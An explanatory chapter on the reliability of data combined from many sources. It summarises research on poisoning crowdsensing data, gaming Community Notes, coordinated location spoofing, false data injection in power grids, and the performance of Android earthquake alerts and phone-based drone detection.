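Some services protect contributors' privacy by adding random noise to each measurement before it leaves the phone, which can make the attack easier. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, explain that attackers can hide false values in that noise because the scoring method allows for scatter in honest reports. Their defence deletes data from contributors whose reports fit the pattern of an attack better than that of honest data with noise added. They chose this rule assuming that attackers would see it and adapt.

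### Manufactured agreement on Community Notes

A recent attack study concerns a system in daily use. On the social network X, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Community Notes, as the system is called, does not simply count votes. It looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, using this model:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

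The program estimates all these values from past ratings, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its support and the quality score stays low. X normally shows a note only if its quality score exceeds 0.40.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that an account's viewpoint is only inferred from its past ratings. One operator can therefore give several accounts opposing histories and then have them endorse the same note. In a simulation based on X's public data, 100 accounts took up positions across most of the range after 100 ratings each. Fewer than ten added ratings would then have pushed 7.0% of the notes with quality scores below the median over the threshold. The figure rises to 10.7% if accounts can reach more extreme positions than in the simulation. None of the worst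 notes, with scores below −0.05, could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

The researchers estimate that an attack costs about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten accounts with verified phone numbers. Their main remedy is to stop attackers from choosing which ratings count. X now also calculates a second score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, costing around $3,000.

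The simulation leaves out the genuine ratings a note receives once it is visible and X's other safeguards, such as its search for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. Real attacks would therefore probably be harder than the simulated ones. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and they deployed the remedy before publishing the attack.

### Network-coverage maps and other public platforms

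Most platforms use simpler methods. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the practices of about a dozen platforms, based mainly on their own documentation. It is therefore a good guide to which checks exist, but not to how many false reports they stop.

OpenSignal and Sensorly map mobile coverage from measurements that an app records in the background. With the user's consent, OpenSignal's app logs signal strength, location and the type of phone. The company then processes the readings in three stages:

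1. Fixed rules remove impossible readings.
2. A trained model looks for unusual readings and gives them less weight.
3. The system combines overlapping readings from many phones, so that a single bad one has little effect.

Sensorly works in much the same way. It gives more weight to measurements that agree with one another instead of using public reputation scores.

Automatic recording prevents typing mistakes and exaggeration, but it does not guarantee a true location. A phone with a spoofed GPS position would record a genuine signal strength in the wrong place. Overlapping readings also give less protection when there are few of them. One reading that is 30 dB too low lowers the average of 100 readings by 0.3 dB, but the average of three by 10 dB. Gheyas and colleagues list sparsely populated areas and coordinated attacks among the main weaknesses.

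Filters can also mistake real local conditions for errors. When a phone mast fails, the first phones to detect the failure send readings that differ sharply from those previously sent by other phones. A filter that gives little weight to unusual readings will hide the outage until enough phones report the same thing.

Safecast, a volunteer network that measures radiation, relies more on known equipment. It uses standard sensors with documented calibration and links every published reading to a device, so others can trace and recheck a suspicious value. Waze ranks its users by points, which they earn for reporting hazards, confirming reports and editing the map, so a high rank may reflect activity as much as accuracy.

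### Posts and photographs

A post or photograph can enter the same calculation once somebody has turned it into a claim about a place and time. The difficulty is usually that sources report on too few of the same events to be compared. Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies, shows each picture to more than 40 people and gives almost no weight to the about 5% of volunteers whose answers are inconsistent. A flooded street, by contrast, may have only one photographer, who has never posted about a flood before.

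MyCoast collects photographs of flooding and storm damage on US coasts. Contributors must give a location, and the platform checks their reports against tide gauges and weather data. If someone reports "major flooding" when the gauge shows an ordinary tide, a person reviews the report. Gheyas and colleagues add that requiring a photograph makes false reports harder to submit. Image generators have weakened that protection, but the platform can still check a report with a generated picture against the tide gauge.

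Such a check has to test the specific claim, as a false alarm in England showed. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in the north-west, a picture on social media, probably AI-generated, appeared to show severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. BBC News reported that Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains over the bridge at about 12:30 a.m. for safety inspections. The bridge was undamaged, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m., after delays to 32 trains.

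Comparing the picture with seismic data would have made it more believable, because the earthquake was real. Reputation scores would not have helped much either, since there was only one picture and no independent witnesses to compare it with. A BBC journalist put it through an AI chatbot, which pointed out places that somebody might have manipulated. That was a reason to doubt the picture, but not enough to justify sending a train across. The inspection settled the question.

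## When several sources agree on a falsehood

The picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster fitted the earthquake data and was still false. Many designers of location systems nevertheless treat agreement between sources as strong evidence, and companies that sell location checks advertise it as such. GeoComply's *Spatial Safeguards*, for example, relies on the "near-impossibility of spoofing several independent, cross-referenced sources at once". The argument has four steps:

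1. An attacker can falsify any single source.
2. Falsifying several sources so that they all support the same wrong answer is very hard.
3. The sources are independent, so no single cause can falsify them all.
4. If the sources agree, their answer is therefore almost certainly true.

### Independence

Agreement between sources is strong evidence mainly when the sources fail independently. Suppose each of three sources is false 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are false in one case in a million. Now suppose a single cause falsifies all three in one case in a thousand. The chance that all are false rises to about one in a thousand, and it stays there even if the system adds ten more sources that the same cause affects.

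Sources that use different technologies can still share an origin. For example, a phone's satellite position may put it on a certain street, its Wi-Fi position may match, and a traffic map may show slow cars there. But the Wi-Fi database and the traffic map were both built from phones' GPS positions. Satellite interference that lasts long enough could corrupt all three sources, and it apparently did corrupt network positions at Jammertest 2024.

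Tests on ordinary data cannot rule out a shared cause of this kind. Normally, tall buildings disturb the satellite position and variations in signal strength disturb the Wi-Fi position, so the two errors may be unrelated. But somebody who wants a phone to appear in another city will shift both positions in the same direction. To spoof the Wi-Fi position, an attacker has to be near the phone, not the false location, and a fraudster who lies about their own location is usually holding the phone. This weakens GeoComply's argument that Wi-Fi positioning is hard to spoof without physical proximity.

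### Three sources of equal weight

In a simple example of sources failing together, a ship is at 0 km on a straight line, and three equally weighted sources report its position. An attacker shifts one, two or all three reports by 5 km. The system averages the reports, discards the one farthest from that average and averages the rest.

| Reports shifted | Reports (km) | Average (km) | Residuals (km) | Final answer |
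|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0, 0, 5 | 1.67 | −1.67, −1.67, 3.33 | 0 km, correct |
| Two | 0, 5, 5 | 3.33 | −3.33, 1.67, 1.67 | 5 km, wrong |
| Three | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 km, wrong |

If one of three reports is false, the method correctly rejects it. If two are false and agree with each other, the true report has the largest residual, so the system rejects that one instead. The two remaining reports agree perfectly, and the system may now be more confident than it was before. If all three are false and agree, the system has no outlier to reject.

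The residuals in the first two rows have the same sizes, so nobody can tell from them whether one source is false or two are. But the attacker needs the false reports to match. If the attacker shifts one by 5 km and the other by 8 km in the opposite direction, the three reports are 0, 5 and −8. The system rejects −8 and is left with two reports that still conflict.

Power engineers knew of this problem long before developers of location services did. Grid operators estimate the state of a network from thousands of meter readings, and they often clean the data by repeatedly removing the reading with the largest residual. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, explain that related errors in several meters can give a good reading the largest residual. Engineers therefore developed methods to examine suspect readings in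 groups. But all these methods first check whether the residuals as a whole are too large, so they never start when the false readings are consistent with one another.

### False additions that leave the residuals unchanged

Liu and colleagues showed exactly which false readings pass that check. They used the standard linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of readings, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the error-free reading each source would produce for any x. When three sources report one position, H is a column of three ones.

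The usual estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds one divided by each source's variance. This is inverse-variance weighting extended to several unknowns. The system then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if their combined size exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, then:

- the new estimate is (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
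- the new residuals are (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by c, and the residuals do not change. A stricter threshold does not help, because the false readings pass whenever the genuine ones would have passed. In the three-source example, c is 5 km and Hc is 5 km for each source.

An attacker does not always have to change every reading. Suppose a system estimates the positions of two ships on a line from three readings: each ship's satellite position, and the distance between the ships as measured by radar. If an attacker shifts both satellite positions by 5 km in the same direction, the distance between them stays the same, so the genuine radar reading agrees with the two false positions. The false additions to the three readings are 5, 5 and 0, which have the form Hc.

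If a shore radar also measured the first ship's position, the attacker would have to falsify that reading too, or the residuals would show a conflict. More generally, the operator can rule out undetectable additions by protecting enough readings to determine every unknown from those readings alone. Here, protecting the shore radar reading and the distance between the ships is enough.

*Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that an undetectable attack generally takes a lot of coordination, but that the structure of the measurement matrix H sometimes lets an attacker succeed by changing only a few measurements. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on a test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. To insert a chosen error into one quantity, an attacker usually needed to control only ten meters, less than 1% of the total.

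The attacker in those simulations had to know the grid's configuration, which is usually hard to obtain, and had to alter the readings before the control centre used them. Location systems lack the first protection, because anyone can work out that a phone's satellite, Wi-Fi and cell positions should all match.

### Why half is the limit

Methods that do not rely on the largest residual can do better, but Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that no method can correct arbitrary errors in half or more of a system's sensors.

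The proof compares two situations that produce identical reports. Suppose two of four sources put a ship at 0 km and the other two put it at 5 km. The ship may be at 0 km, with an attacker adding 5 km to two reports, or at 5 km, with an attacker subtracting 5 km from the other two. Any method that uses only the reports, regardless of its computing power or training, must therefore give the same answer in both situations, and that answer is wrong in at least one.

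With *p* sensors, a method can correct at most *p*/2 − 1 (rounded up) false ones. That is one false sensor out of three or four, two out of five, and four out of ten.

Detecting a falsehood requires fewer unfalsified sources than correcting it. If nine of ten sources report the same false position and one reports the true one, the system can detect the disagreement. A single unfalsified source is enough to raise an alarm, provided that its reading depends on the falsified quantity and is precise enough to show the discrepancy. The system can find the true position from the reports alone only if most of the sources are unfalsified.

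Some systems cannot correct even that many errors. In the example of the two ships without a shore radar, suppose an attacker shifts only the first ship's satellite position. The two positions and the distance between the ships now conflict, but a single error in any of the three would explain the conflict equally well. The system therefore cannot correct even one error, although two of its three readings are accurate.

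A system can correct *q* false sensors if and only if every change in the true state would alter the readings of more than 2*q* sensors. Moving both ships together alters only two of the three readings, so this system cannot correct even one false sensor.

Watching for longer can help, because a change that a sensor misses at first may affect its readings later. Fawzi and colleagues studied systems that change over time according to known linear rules, and assumed that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. In these systems, watching for more time steps than there are unknown quantities brings no further benefit.

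The limit applies when the errors can take any value and the system has no other information. Outside information can show which position is correct. If the point 5 km along the line is on dry land, the ship is at 0 km, however many sources place it inland. Evidence that an attacker could not have reached one of the sensors has the same effect.

### What medians can and cannot do

In principle, the best method is to find the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, but this can take an impractical amount of computing for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the absolute residuals, which a computer can do efficiently. When equally weighted sources each report a value for the same quantity, this method gives the median.

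Suppose five honest sources put a phone at −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 m, and four false ones put it at 5,000 m. The average is 2,222 m. The median is the fifth of the nine ordered values, 20 m. The four false reports have moved the median from 0 m to 20 m, but they cannot move it beyond the range of the honest reports. With five false sources, the median is halfway between 20 m and 5,000 m, and with six it is 5,000 m.

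A trimmed average drops the same number of values from each end and averages the rest, so it tolerates only as many false values on one side as it drops from that side. If the system drops two from each end in this example, two false values remain and the result is 2,006 m.

When there are many honest sources whose errors follow a bell curve, the median's error is about 25% larger than the average's. This loss of precision is often acceptable because the median protects against a minority of false reports.

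Weighting the sources can remove that protection. A weighted median tolerates false sources only while they have less than half the total weight, and a single trusted source can have more than half. Suppose a phone has a satellite position with an error of 5 m, and Wi-Fi, cell and Bluetooth positions with errors of 20 m each. If the system divides each absolute residual by the source's error before adding them up, the satellite position has a weight of 1/5, or 0.2, and the other three have 0.15 together. The satellite position then has more than half the total weight, so the weighted median always equals it, however far an attacker moves it.

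The median also counts every source as separate, even when several have the same origin. In the traffic example, eleven invented phones outnumbered ten real ones and determined the median. Three copies of one auction record would do the same against two genuine measurements. Truth discovery has the same weakness because it gives high scores to sources that agree.

### An attack on the agreement check

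Some services already require location sources to agree. Mobile banking apps, for instance, may compare a phone's satellite, network and internet-address positions. In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) tried to defeat this check by making all three kinds of evidence point to the same wrong place. On a real phone, the satellite, network and combined positions on the map moved there together, as in the last row of the three-source table.

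They also tested a simpler attack, costing less than $50, that blocked the satellite signals and supplied false Wi-Fi data, so they had only one kind of evidence to falsify. These results weaken the claim that consistent falsification is very hard, at least when the attacker can get close to the phone.

Their countermeasure builds on the Guardian Positioning System, which compares positions calculated from many subsets of the available signals. The new version also tries to recover the true position:

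1. It averages the positions from all subsets, giving more weight to the more certain ones.
2. It measures how far each subset's position is from that average.
3. It discards subsets that are unusually far away, typically more than three standard deviations above the mean distance.
4. It repeats these steps until it has nothing left to discard, then averages the remaining positions.

The method starts from an average that includes the false data, so it can discard the honest subsets if too many signals are false. It also needs many subsets, because with ten or fewer, no distance can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the rule would never discard anything.

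Liu and Papadimitratos prove that recovery from a coordinated attack works if the honest subsets outnumber those that give a false position without contradicting themselves. The proof treats ordinary measurement errors as negligible and uses a stricter rule for discarding subsets. Take ten Wi-Fi access points, at least three of which are needed for a position:

- With two false access points, there are 219 honest subsets and 92 false ones, so the proof guarantees recovery.
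- With three false access points, there are 99 honest subsets and 175 false ones, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Recovery may still succeed in the second case, but it is guaranteed only for up to two false access points in ten, compared with the general limit of four. Detection again requires less than recovery, because according to the analysis, one kind of source with just enough honest signals to calculate a position can reveal the attack.

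For the coordinated tests, the researchers recorded five walks in Kista, a district of Stockholm with many wireless networks. They fed the false satellite signals into the phone through a cable so no other device received them. In some tests, the false position drifted gradually from the true one.

At false alarm rates between 5% and 20%, the new method improved the detection rate by 41% to 48% over the researchers' earlier method. The earlier method relied on the network position, so it counted the false Wi-Fi data as confirmation. Google's combined location relied less on the network and gave better detection than the earlier method. A detector that predicted the phone's movement from its sensors caught almost none of the attacks, because the error grew slowly.

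The improvement in the recovered position was less consistent:

| Method | Median error | Error exceeded in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 33 m | 201 m |
| Researchers' earlier method | 38 m | 201 m |
| Google's combined location | 96 m | 207 m |
| Prediction from movement | 142 m | 328 m |
| Network position | 154 m | 227 m |

The new method's median error was about a third of Google's, but its errors were hardly smaller in the worst fifth of cases. On the drives at Jammertest 2024, where only the satellite signals were false, Google's median error was lower (34 m against 75 m) but its average error was higher (303 m against 254 m). An app that switched to the recovered position after every alarm would therefore sometimes replace a good position with a worse one.

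Like Guardian, the method needs enough genuine signals nearby. It also takes access point locations from WiGLE, a public database that volunteers compile. The researchers used a language model to guess from each network's name whether the access point was fixed or mobile. This can remove a passenger's hotspot, but it cannot show whether the positions the volunteers recorded were correct.

### Slow drift in self-driving cars

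The sources in the earlier examples all report at the same moment, but many systems also use their own previous estimate, which can carry a falsehood forward. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in the positioning software of Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

Apollo combined satellite positions with readings from motion sensors and a laser scanner, and matched the scanner's measurements to a stored map. It used a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its last estimate and its movement, then shifts the prediction towards each new reading. The shift is larger when the reading seems precise or the prediction seems uncertain. The filter treats a reading as an outlier if it is too far from the prediction.

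Fusion usually resisted false satellite positions. The researchers searched for the worst effect a ten-second attack could have at many points in a recorded drive. In 76% of cases, it would not have pushed the car off a local road. In simulated data without sensor noise, the position error never exceeded 8 cm, because the laser positions kept correcting it.

In 14% of cases, however, the error exceeded 2 m and grew faster and faster. This tended to happen when both the laser matching and the filter were uncertain, so the false satellite positions received more weight. Each new prediction then started from an estimate that was already wrong, and eventually the genuine laser positions were so far from the prediction that the filter rejected them as outliers. The filter's previous estimate had in effect become a second false source, which together with the satellite positions outweighed the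 laser positions.

The 2020 experiments used recorded drives and a simulator, not cars on the road. The researchers could obtain only one production-grade system of this type, Apollo's, so they could not establish whether other companies' cars had the same weakness. As a short-term defence, they recommended checking the result against an independent source, such as a camera that detects lane markings.

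Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built that defence. It compares the car's distance from the centre of its lane according to the fused position with the distance that the camera measures. To catch a slow drift, it adds up small disagreements over time:

new total = previous total + gap − allowance

The total never falls below zero, and the system raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.1 m and a threshold of 2 m, for example, a steady gap of 0.3 m adds 0.2 m per check and sets off the alarm at the 11th check, after about half a second at 20 checks per second. Gaps smaller than the allowance do not increase the total.

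The defence detected all 562 simulated attacks without a false alarm. But the attacks all used data from only four recorded drives, and the researchers calculated what the camera would have seen during each one. They also tested the defence in a simulator and on a real vehicle chassis, where it stopped the vehicle within its lane.

The researchers examined whether the camera was a separate source and found that the laser matching hardly depended on lane markings, so the camera added information missing from the fused position. They warned that this independence would disappear once attackers knew about the defence and targeted the camera too. In their tests, an attacker who knew how the defence worked and tried to avoid an alarm could not push the car far enough to succeed. They did not test simultaneous attacks on the positioning and the camera, which they considered too difficult at the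 time.

After an alarm, the car brakes in its lane. While braking, it gives less weight to whichever source reports larger deviations from the centre of the lane, rather than relying on the camera alone. This rule avoids using the error figures that normally determine the weights, because an attacker may also control them.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) proposed detecting gradual spoofing with the car's motion sensors instead of a camera. At each step, the method compares the car's movement according to the satellites with its movement according to the sensors. A neural network then examines the gap, how fast it is changing and whether that change is speeding up. The method's F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision, were 0.95 and 0.98 on two sets of driving data, though these contained few separate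 drives. The method assumes that the attacker does not control the motion sensors.

### Separate causes, owners and supply chains

Agreement becomes strong evidence again when no single event, person or supplier could have falsified all the sources. A designer can check this for each pair:

| Sources that agree | Physical cause | Owner | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS and Galileo positions on one phone | Shared: radio interference can affect both | Separate satellite operators, but one phone owner | Shared: one receiver |
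| Satellite position and gyroscope on one phone | Separate | Shared: whoever controls the phone | Shared: the phone's software |
| Location files from two brokers | Shared: the phones' own positioning | Separate | Often shared: the same app or auction |
| A ship's AIS position and a radar satellite image | Separate | Separate | Separate |

Only the last pair is separate in all three respects. To make both sources support the same false position, an attacker would have to falsify the ship's broadcast and also either place a suitable ship at that position or alter the space agency's image. These tasks require different skills and access, so each additional source makes the deception harder. With two brokers' files, one false record at the start of the chain may be enough to put the same falsehood in both.

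Separate sources are often less precise, so ordinary weighting gives them almost no influence. Suppose three sources with errors of 5 m share a cause, and a fourth with an error of 100 m is separate. If each source is weighted by one over its error squared, the three have a combined weight of 3/25 and the fourth has 1/10,000, a ratio of 1,200 to 1. If an attacker shifts the three by 5 km, the combined position moves by 4,996 m.

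The same imprecise source works well as a check when it is kept out of the average. A gap of 5 km is about 50 times what ordinary errors would produce, so the test for disagreement between two sources would raise an alarm at any reasonable threshold. The alarm does not show which side is right. In response, a self-driving car can stop in its lane, and a bank can hold a payment until the customer confirms it another way.

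## How reliable the combined answer is in practice

A bank that holds a payment because two location sources disagree needs to know how often such alarms are correct, and how many frauds set off no alarm at all. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the other, so describing its reliability takes several measures:

- Detection rate: the share of real events that the system detects. For a detector of false data, the events are the false reports.
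- Precision: the share of its alarms that are correct.
- Delay: the time between the event and the answer. A correct warning that arrives too late is of little use.
- Calibration: whether the stated confidence matches the results. Of all the statements that a well-calibrated system makes with 90% confidence, 90% are true.
- Behaviour when inputs fail: what the system reports when data is missing, degraded or false.

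Android Earthquake Alerts, which Google runs on the public's phones, is unusually well measured. It has sent more than a billion alerts since 2021, according to *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026).

### How phones detect an earthquake

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. Primary waves travel at about 6 km/s and do little damage, while secondary waves travel at 3 to 4 km/s and cause most of the destruction, as ETV Bharat's *How Google Warned Android Users Seconds Before Venezuela's Earthquakes Struck* (2026) explains. The system tries to detect the first kind and warn people before the second arrives. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, describe the process:

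1. A phone that is plugged in and lying still tells Google's server that it is available.
2. Software on the phone watches the accelerometer, the sensor that rotates the screen, for the sudden change that an earthquake wave would cause.
3. If it finds one, the phone sends its measurements and approximate location to the server.
4. The server looks for an earthquake whose place and starting time would explain which phones reacted and when. It declares an earthquake when one candidate fits well enough.
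5. It estimates the magnitude and depth, calculates how far the shaking will reach, and alerts phones in that area. It repeats the calculation as more phones report.

Google sends alerts only when it estimates a magnitude of about 4.5 or more. A "Be Aware" alert, for weak shaking, is an ordinary notification. A "Take Action" alert, for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone.

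The delay limits who can benefit. At 3.5 km/s, secondary waves take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 km away, but less than six seconds to reach one 20 km away. An alert sent six seconds after the earthquake begins gives the farther town 23 seconds of warning and the nearer one none, although the shaking is usually strongest there.

### False alerts and wrong magnitudes

By March 2024, the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and three of these were false alarms, which gives a precision of 99.8% by event. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alarms, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third, according to Live Science.

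*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a user survey in which 85% of people who received an alert felt shaking. Only 36% received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. Live Science wrongly described the 85% as the share of people in an earthquake who received an alert. The survey cannot measure that share, because it was attached to the alerts and people who received no alert never saw the questions.

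The count of false alerts also does not reflect how badly the system underestimated a real earthquake. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye at 04:17. It and a second large earthquake that day killed more than 55,000 people. The system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy by a factor of about 22,000. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent 469 "Take Action" alerts, although ten million people could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. Another half a million people received the weaker alert, which does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

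This was hard to predict from the system's typical errors. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. If errors followed a bell curve with a median size of 0.50, an error of 2.9 would occur about once in 11,000 earthquakes, or once in 15 years at the system's rate of about 60 alerted earthquakes a month. An error that large occurred within two years of the first alerts, and the system underestimated the second earthquake as well. A bell curve therefore describes the errors for very large earthquakes poorly, probably because the fault is still breaking when the system makes its first estimates.

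Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, and the system generated ten million "Take Action" alerts. This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which earthquake the new version had to handle. The system had a new test in June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 and 7.5 struck Venezuela. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi describes videos in which the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds after an alert. The videos show that some people had a useful warning, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate because people who received no alert could not film one.

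### The Marmara evaluation

Mousavi and colleagues more systematically assessed a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara on 23 April 2025. They divided the region into cells about 20 km across, compared the time of the first alert in each cell with the calculated arrival of the secondary wave, and counted the residents. The percentages are therefore based on where alerts arrived in time, as if every resident had a working Android phone online.

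| | "Be Aware" (weak shaking) | "Take Action" (moderate or stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the shaken area | about 40 million | about 8 million |
| Alert in time | 90% | almost none |
| Alert too late | 1% or less | 1% |
| No alert of this kind | 9% | 99% |

The "Be Aware" alerts had a precision of 99% and gave a median warning of 56 seconds. The few people on land whose area received a "Take Action" alert got it 7 to 18 seconds after the stronger shaking arrived. Most of the others had at least received the weaker "Be Aware" alert. The earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m., and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker alert would not have woken most people at night.

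They attribute the missing "Take Action" alerts to the magnitude estimate, which stopped at 6.04. Judging by their own figures, the estimated depth seems to have mattered too. As the magnitude estimate rose from 5.82 to 6.04, the depth estimate rose from 18 to 32 km, and the radius of this stronger alert grew by less than a kilometre, to 29 km. Seven seconds later, the magnitude estimate was back at 5.82, the depth estimate had fallen to 12 km and the radius was 37 km. Istanbul was 75 km from the epicentre and had moderate shaking, so a correct magnitude alone might not have extended the alert that far.

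The good result for weak shaking depends on the researchers' estimate of where people felt it. They based this estimate on official maps and reports, and on a survey of people who had searched Google for earthquake information. Of 239,779 respondents, 97% said they had felt shaking, but people who felt nothing had less reason to search. If the shaken area was smaller than the researchers estimated, some of the alerts they counted as correct were false.

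Recipients' answers were also less favourable than the calculation. Of 67,056 people who answered the survey attached to the alert, 50.5% said the alert came before the shaking. The researchers think the difference comes mainly from how people perceive and remember a sudden event. The respondents were volunteers, so their answers may not represent everyone who received an alert.

When its inputs failed, the phone system underestimated an aftershock and sent no alert. The aftershock struck about two minutes after the main earthquake. Seismological agencies put its magnitude at between 4.7 and 5.9, but the phone system estimated 4.13. Only 1,084 phones had reacted, compared with about 66,000 in the main earthquake. People may have picked up their phones to read the first alert, so the phones were no longer lying still. The ground was also still moving from the main earthquake, which made the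 start of the aftershock harder to recognise.

All the researchers worked for Google, and the phone data is not public. They caution that they studied only one case, which was highly successful and of a size that suits early warning. TechSpot quotes Allen Husker, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, who called the system very impressive but said independent access to its data and algorithms would build confidence.

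### Why it works for earthquakes

The system has many sensors close to the event. In the Marmara earthquake, 560 phones reacted within 30 km of the epicentre, an area with only two seismic stations. A phone is a much poorer instrument than a seismometer, but hundreds of phones lying on different tables seldom move at the same moment by accident. This advantage disappears in thinly populated areas.

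The server can also check whether the reports spread at the speed of a seismic wave. A primary wave crosses 60 km in ten seconds, while thunder would take almost three minutes and a mass notification reaches phones everywhere at nearly the same time. These differences in timing should distinguish most disturbances from earthquakes, though some still get through, as happened with the three false alerts. Phones send only approximate locations to protect privacy, which probably makes the differences harder to detect.

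Earthquake alerts can also be checked quickly against ground truth. At about 2 a.m. on 14 February 2025, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro displayed warnings of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake off the Brazilian coast. Brazil's seismometers can register tremors below magnitude 2 and had recorded nothing, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Google apologised and suspended the alerts in Brazil (Bonggolto, *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*). Google told Brasil de Fato (2025) that its system had detected phone signals near the coast, which does not explain what made the phones react.

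Nature does not try to deceive the system, either. An earthquake cannot change its waves because somebody has published a paper about detecting them.

### Listening for drones

LRT's *Lithuanian startup launches open-source network to detect Shahed-type drones* (2026) describes Drone Rada, a network in Lithuania that uses phones in a similar way against an opponent who can adapt. A startup and activists launched it in June. Verified volunteers leave an unused Android phone plugged in near a window, and an app listens for the low-frequency engine sound of Shahed-type attack drones. If several nearby phones record the same sound, the system can estimate where the drone is. The organisers publish an interactive map and want 10,000 active users.

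In acoustic networks of this kind, each sensor sends a server its identity, its coordinates and the time it detected the drone, and the server calculates the drone's position, according to DSIAC's *What is an acoustic drone detection system?* (2025). Sound from a drone 3 km away takes about nine seconds to arrive. At 180 km/h, the drone flies 450 m in that time, so the server has to allow for its movement.

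Requiring several phones to agree removes most chance errors. Suppose 10,000 phones form 2,000 groups of five neighbours, and each phone mistakes some noise for a drone once a day, at a random moment. If an alarm requires two phones in a group to react in the same minute, the network will raise about 14 false alarms a day. If it requires three, the network will raise about one every 100 days. But if a motorcycle that sounds like a drone passes all five phones, they may all make the same mistake, and requiring agreement will not prevent the false alarm.

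An opponent can deliberately cause several phones to make the same error, for example by playing a recording, or can avoid detection by changing the engine. Verifying volunteers makes it harder to add fake phones, but does not stop real phones from picking up a false sound. A public map could show the opponent which attempts had worked.

An opponent may even intend to cause false alarms. In May 2026, drone incidents in Lithuania led to nationwide air alerts, a temporary halt at Vilnius Airport and the relocation of senior politicians. Bajarūnas uses these incidents in *Hybrid and kinetic threats posed by drones in Lithuania* to show how a single cheap, unidentified object can become a national security problem.

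Ground truth is also harder to obtain for drones than for earthquakes. IntelliNews' *Lithuania plans AI-based air defence network after drone incursions* (2026) reports that some drones that entered Lithuania crashed in view of civilian cameras, but others disappeared from radar and nobody recovered them. An alarm based on phone data may therefore have been correct even if searchers find nothing.

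LRT's account of the launch gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for Drone Rada. The organisers could measure the first by flying drones on known routes and the second by recording on ordinary nights without drones. The detection rate would apply only to the engines they tested. These rates will matter more if the network's data is used in a larger system. Lithuania's defence ministry is planning an AI platform that would combine radar, cameras and mobile phones, and IntelliNews quotes an industry representative who considers the project challenging even by international standards.

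### Base rates

A detector with known error rates can still have very different precision in different places. Google issued alerts for 203 earthquakes in Türkiye between June 2021 and September 2025. One additional false alert would have left the precision at 99.5%. In a country with no strong earthquakes in the same period, one false alert would mean a precision of zero, even with the same phones and software. By October 2026, the system covered more than 200 countries and regions, up from 98, which must include many where strong earthquakes are rare.

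The same arithmetic applies to a system that looks for false ship tracks. If a share *b* of all tracks is false, *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *Db* / (*Db* + *F*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of false tracks and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. The first two columns of the table show its results on 10,000 tracks in a calm area and in a contested one. The last column shows the results if the detector also gets worse in the contested area, catching 60% of false tracks and flagging 30% of genuine ones. These two rates are made up for illustration.

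| | Calm, 1% of tracks false | Contested, 30% false | Contested, 30% false, weaker detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tracks caught | 95 | 2,850 | 1,800 |
| Genuine tracks flagged | 495 | 350 | 2,100 |
| Precision | 16% | 89% | 46% |
| False tracks missed | 5 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Share of unflagged tracks that are false | 0.05% | 2.2% | 20% |

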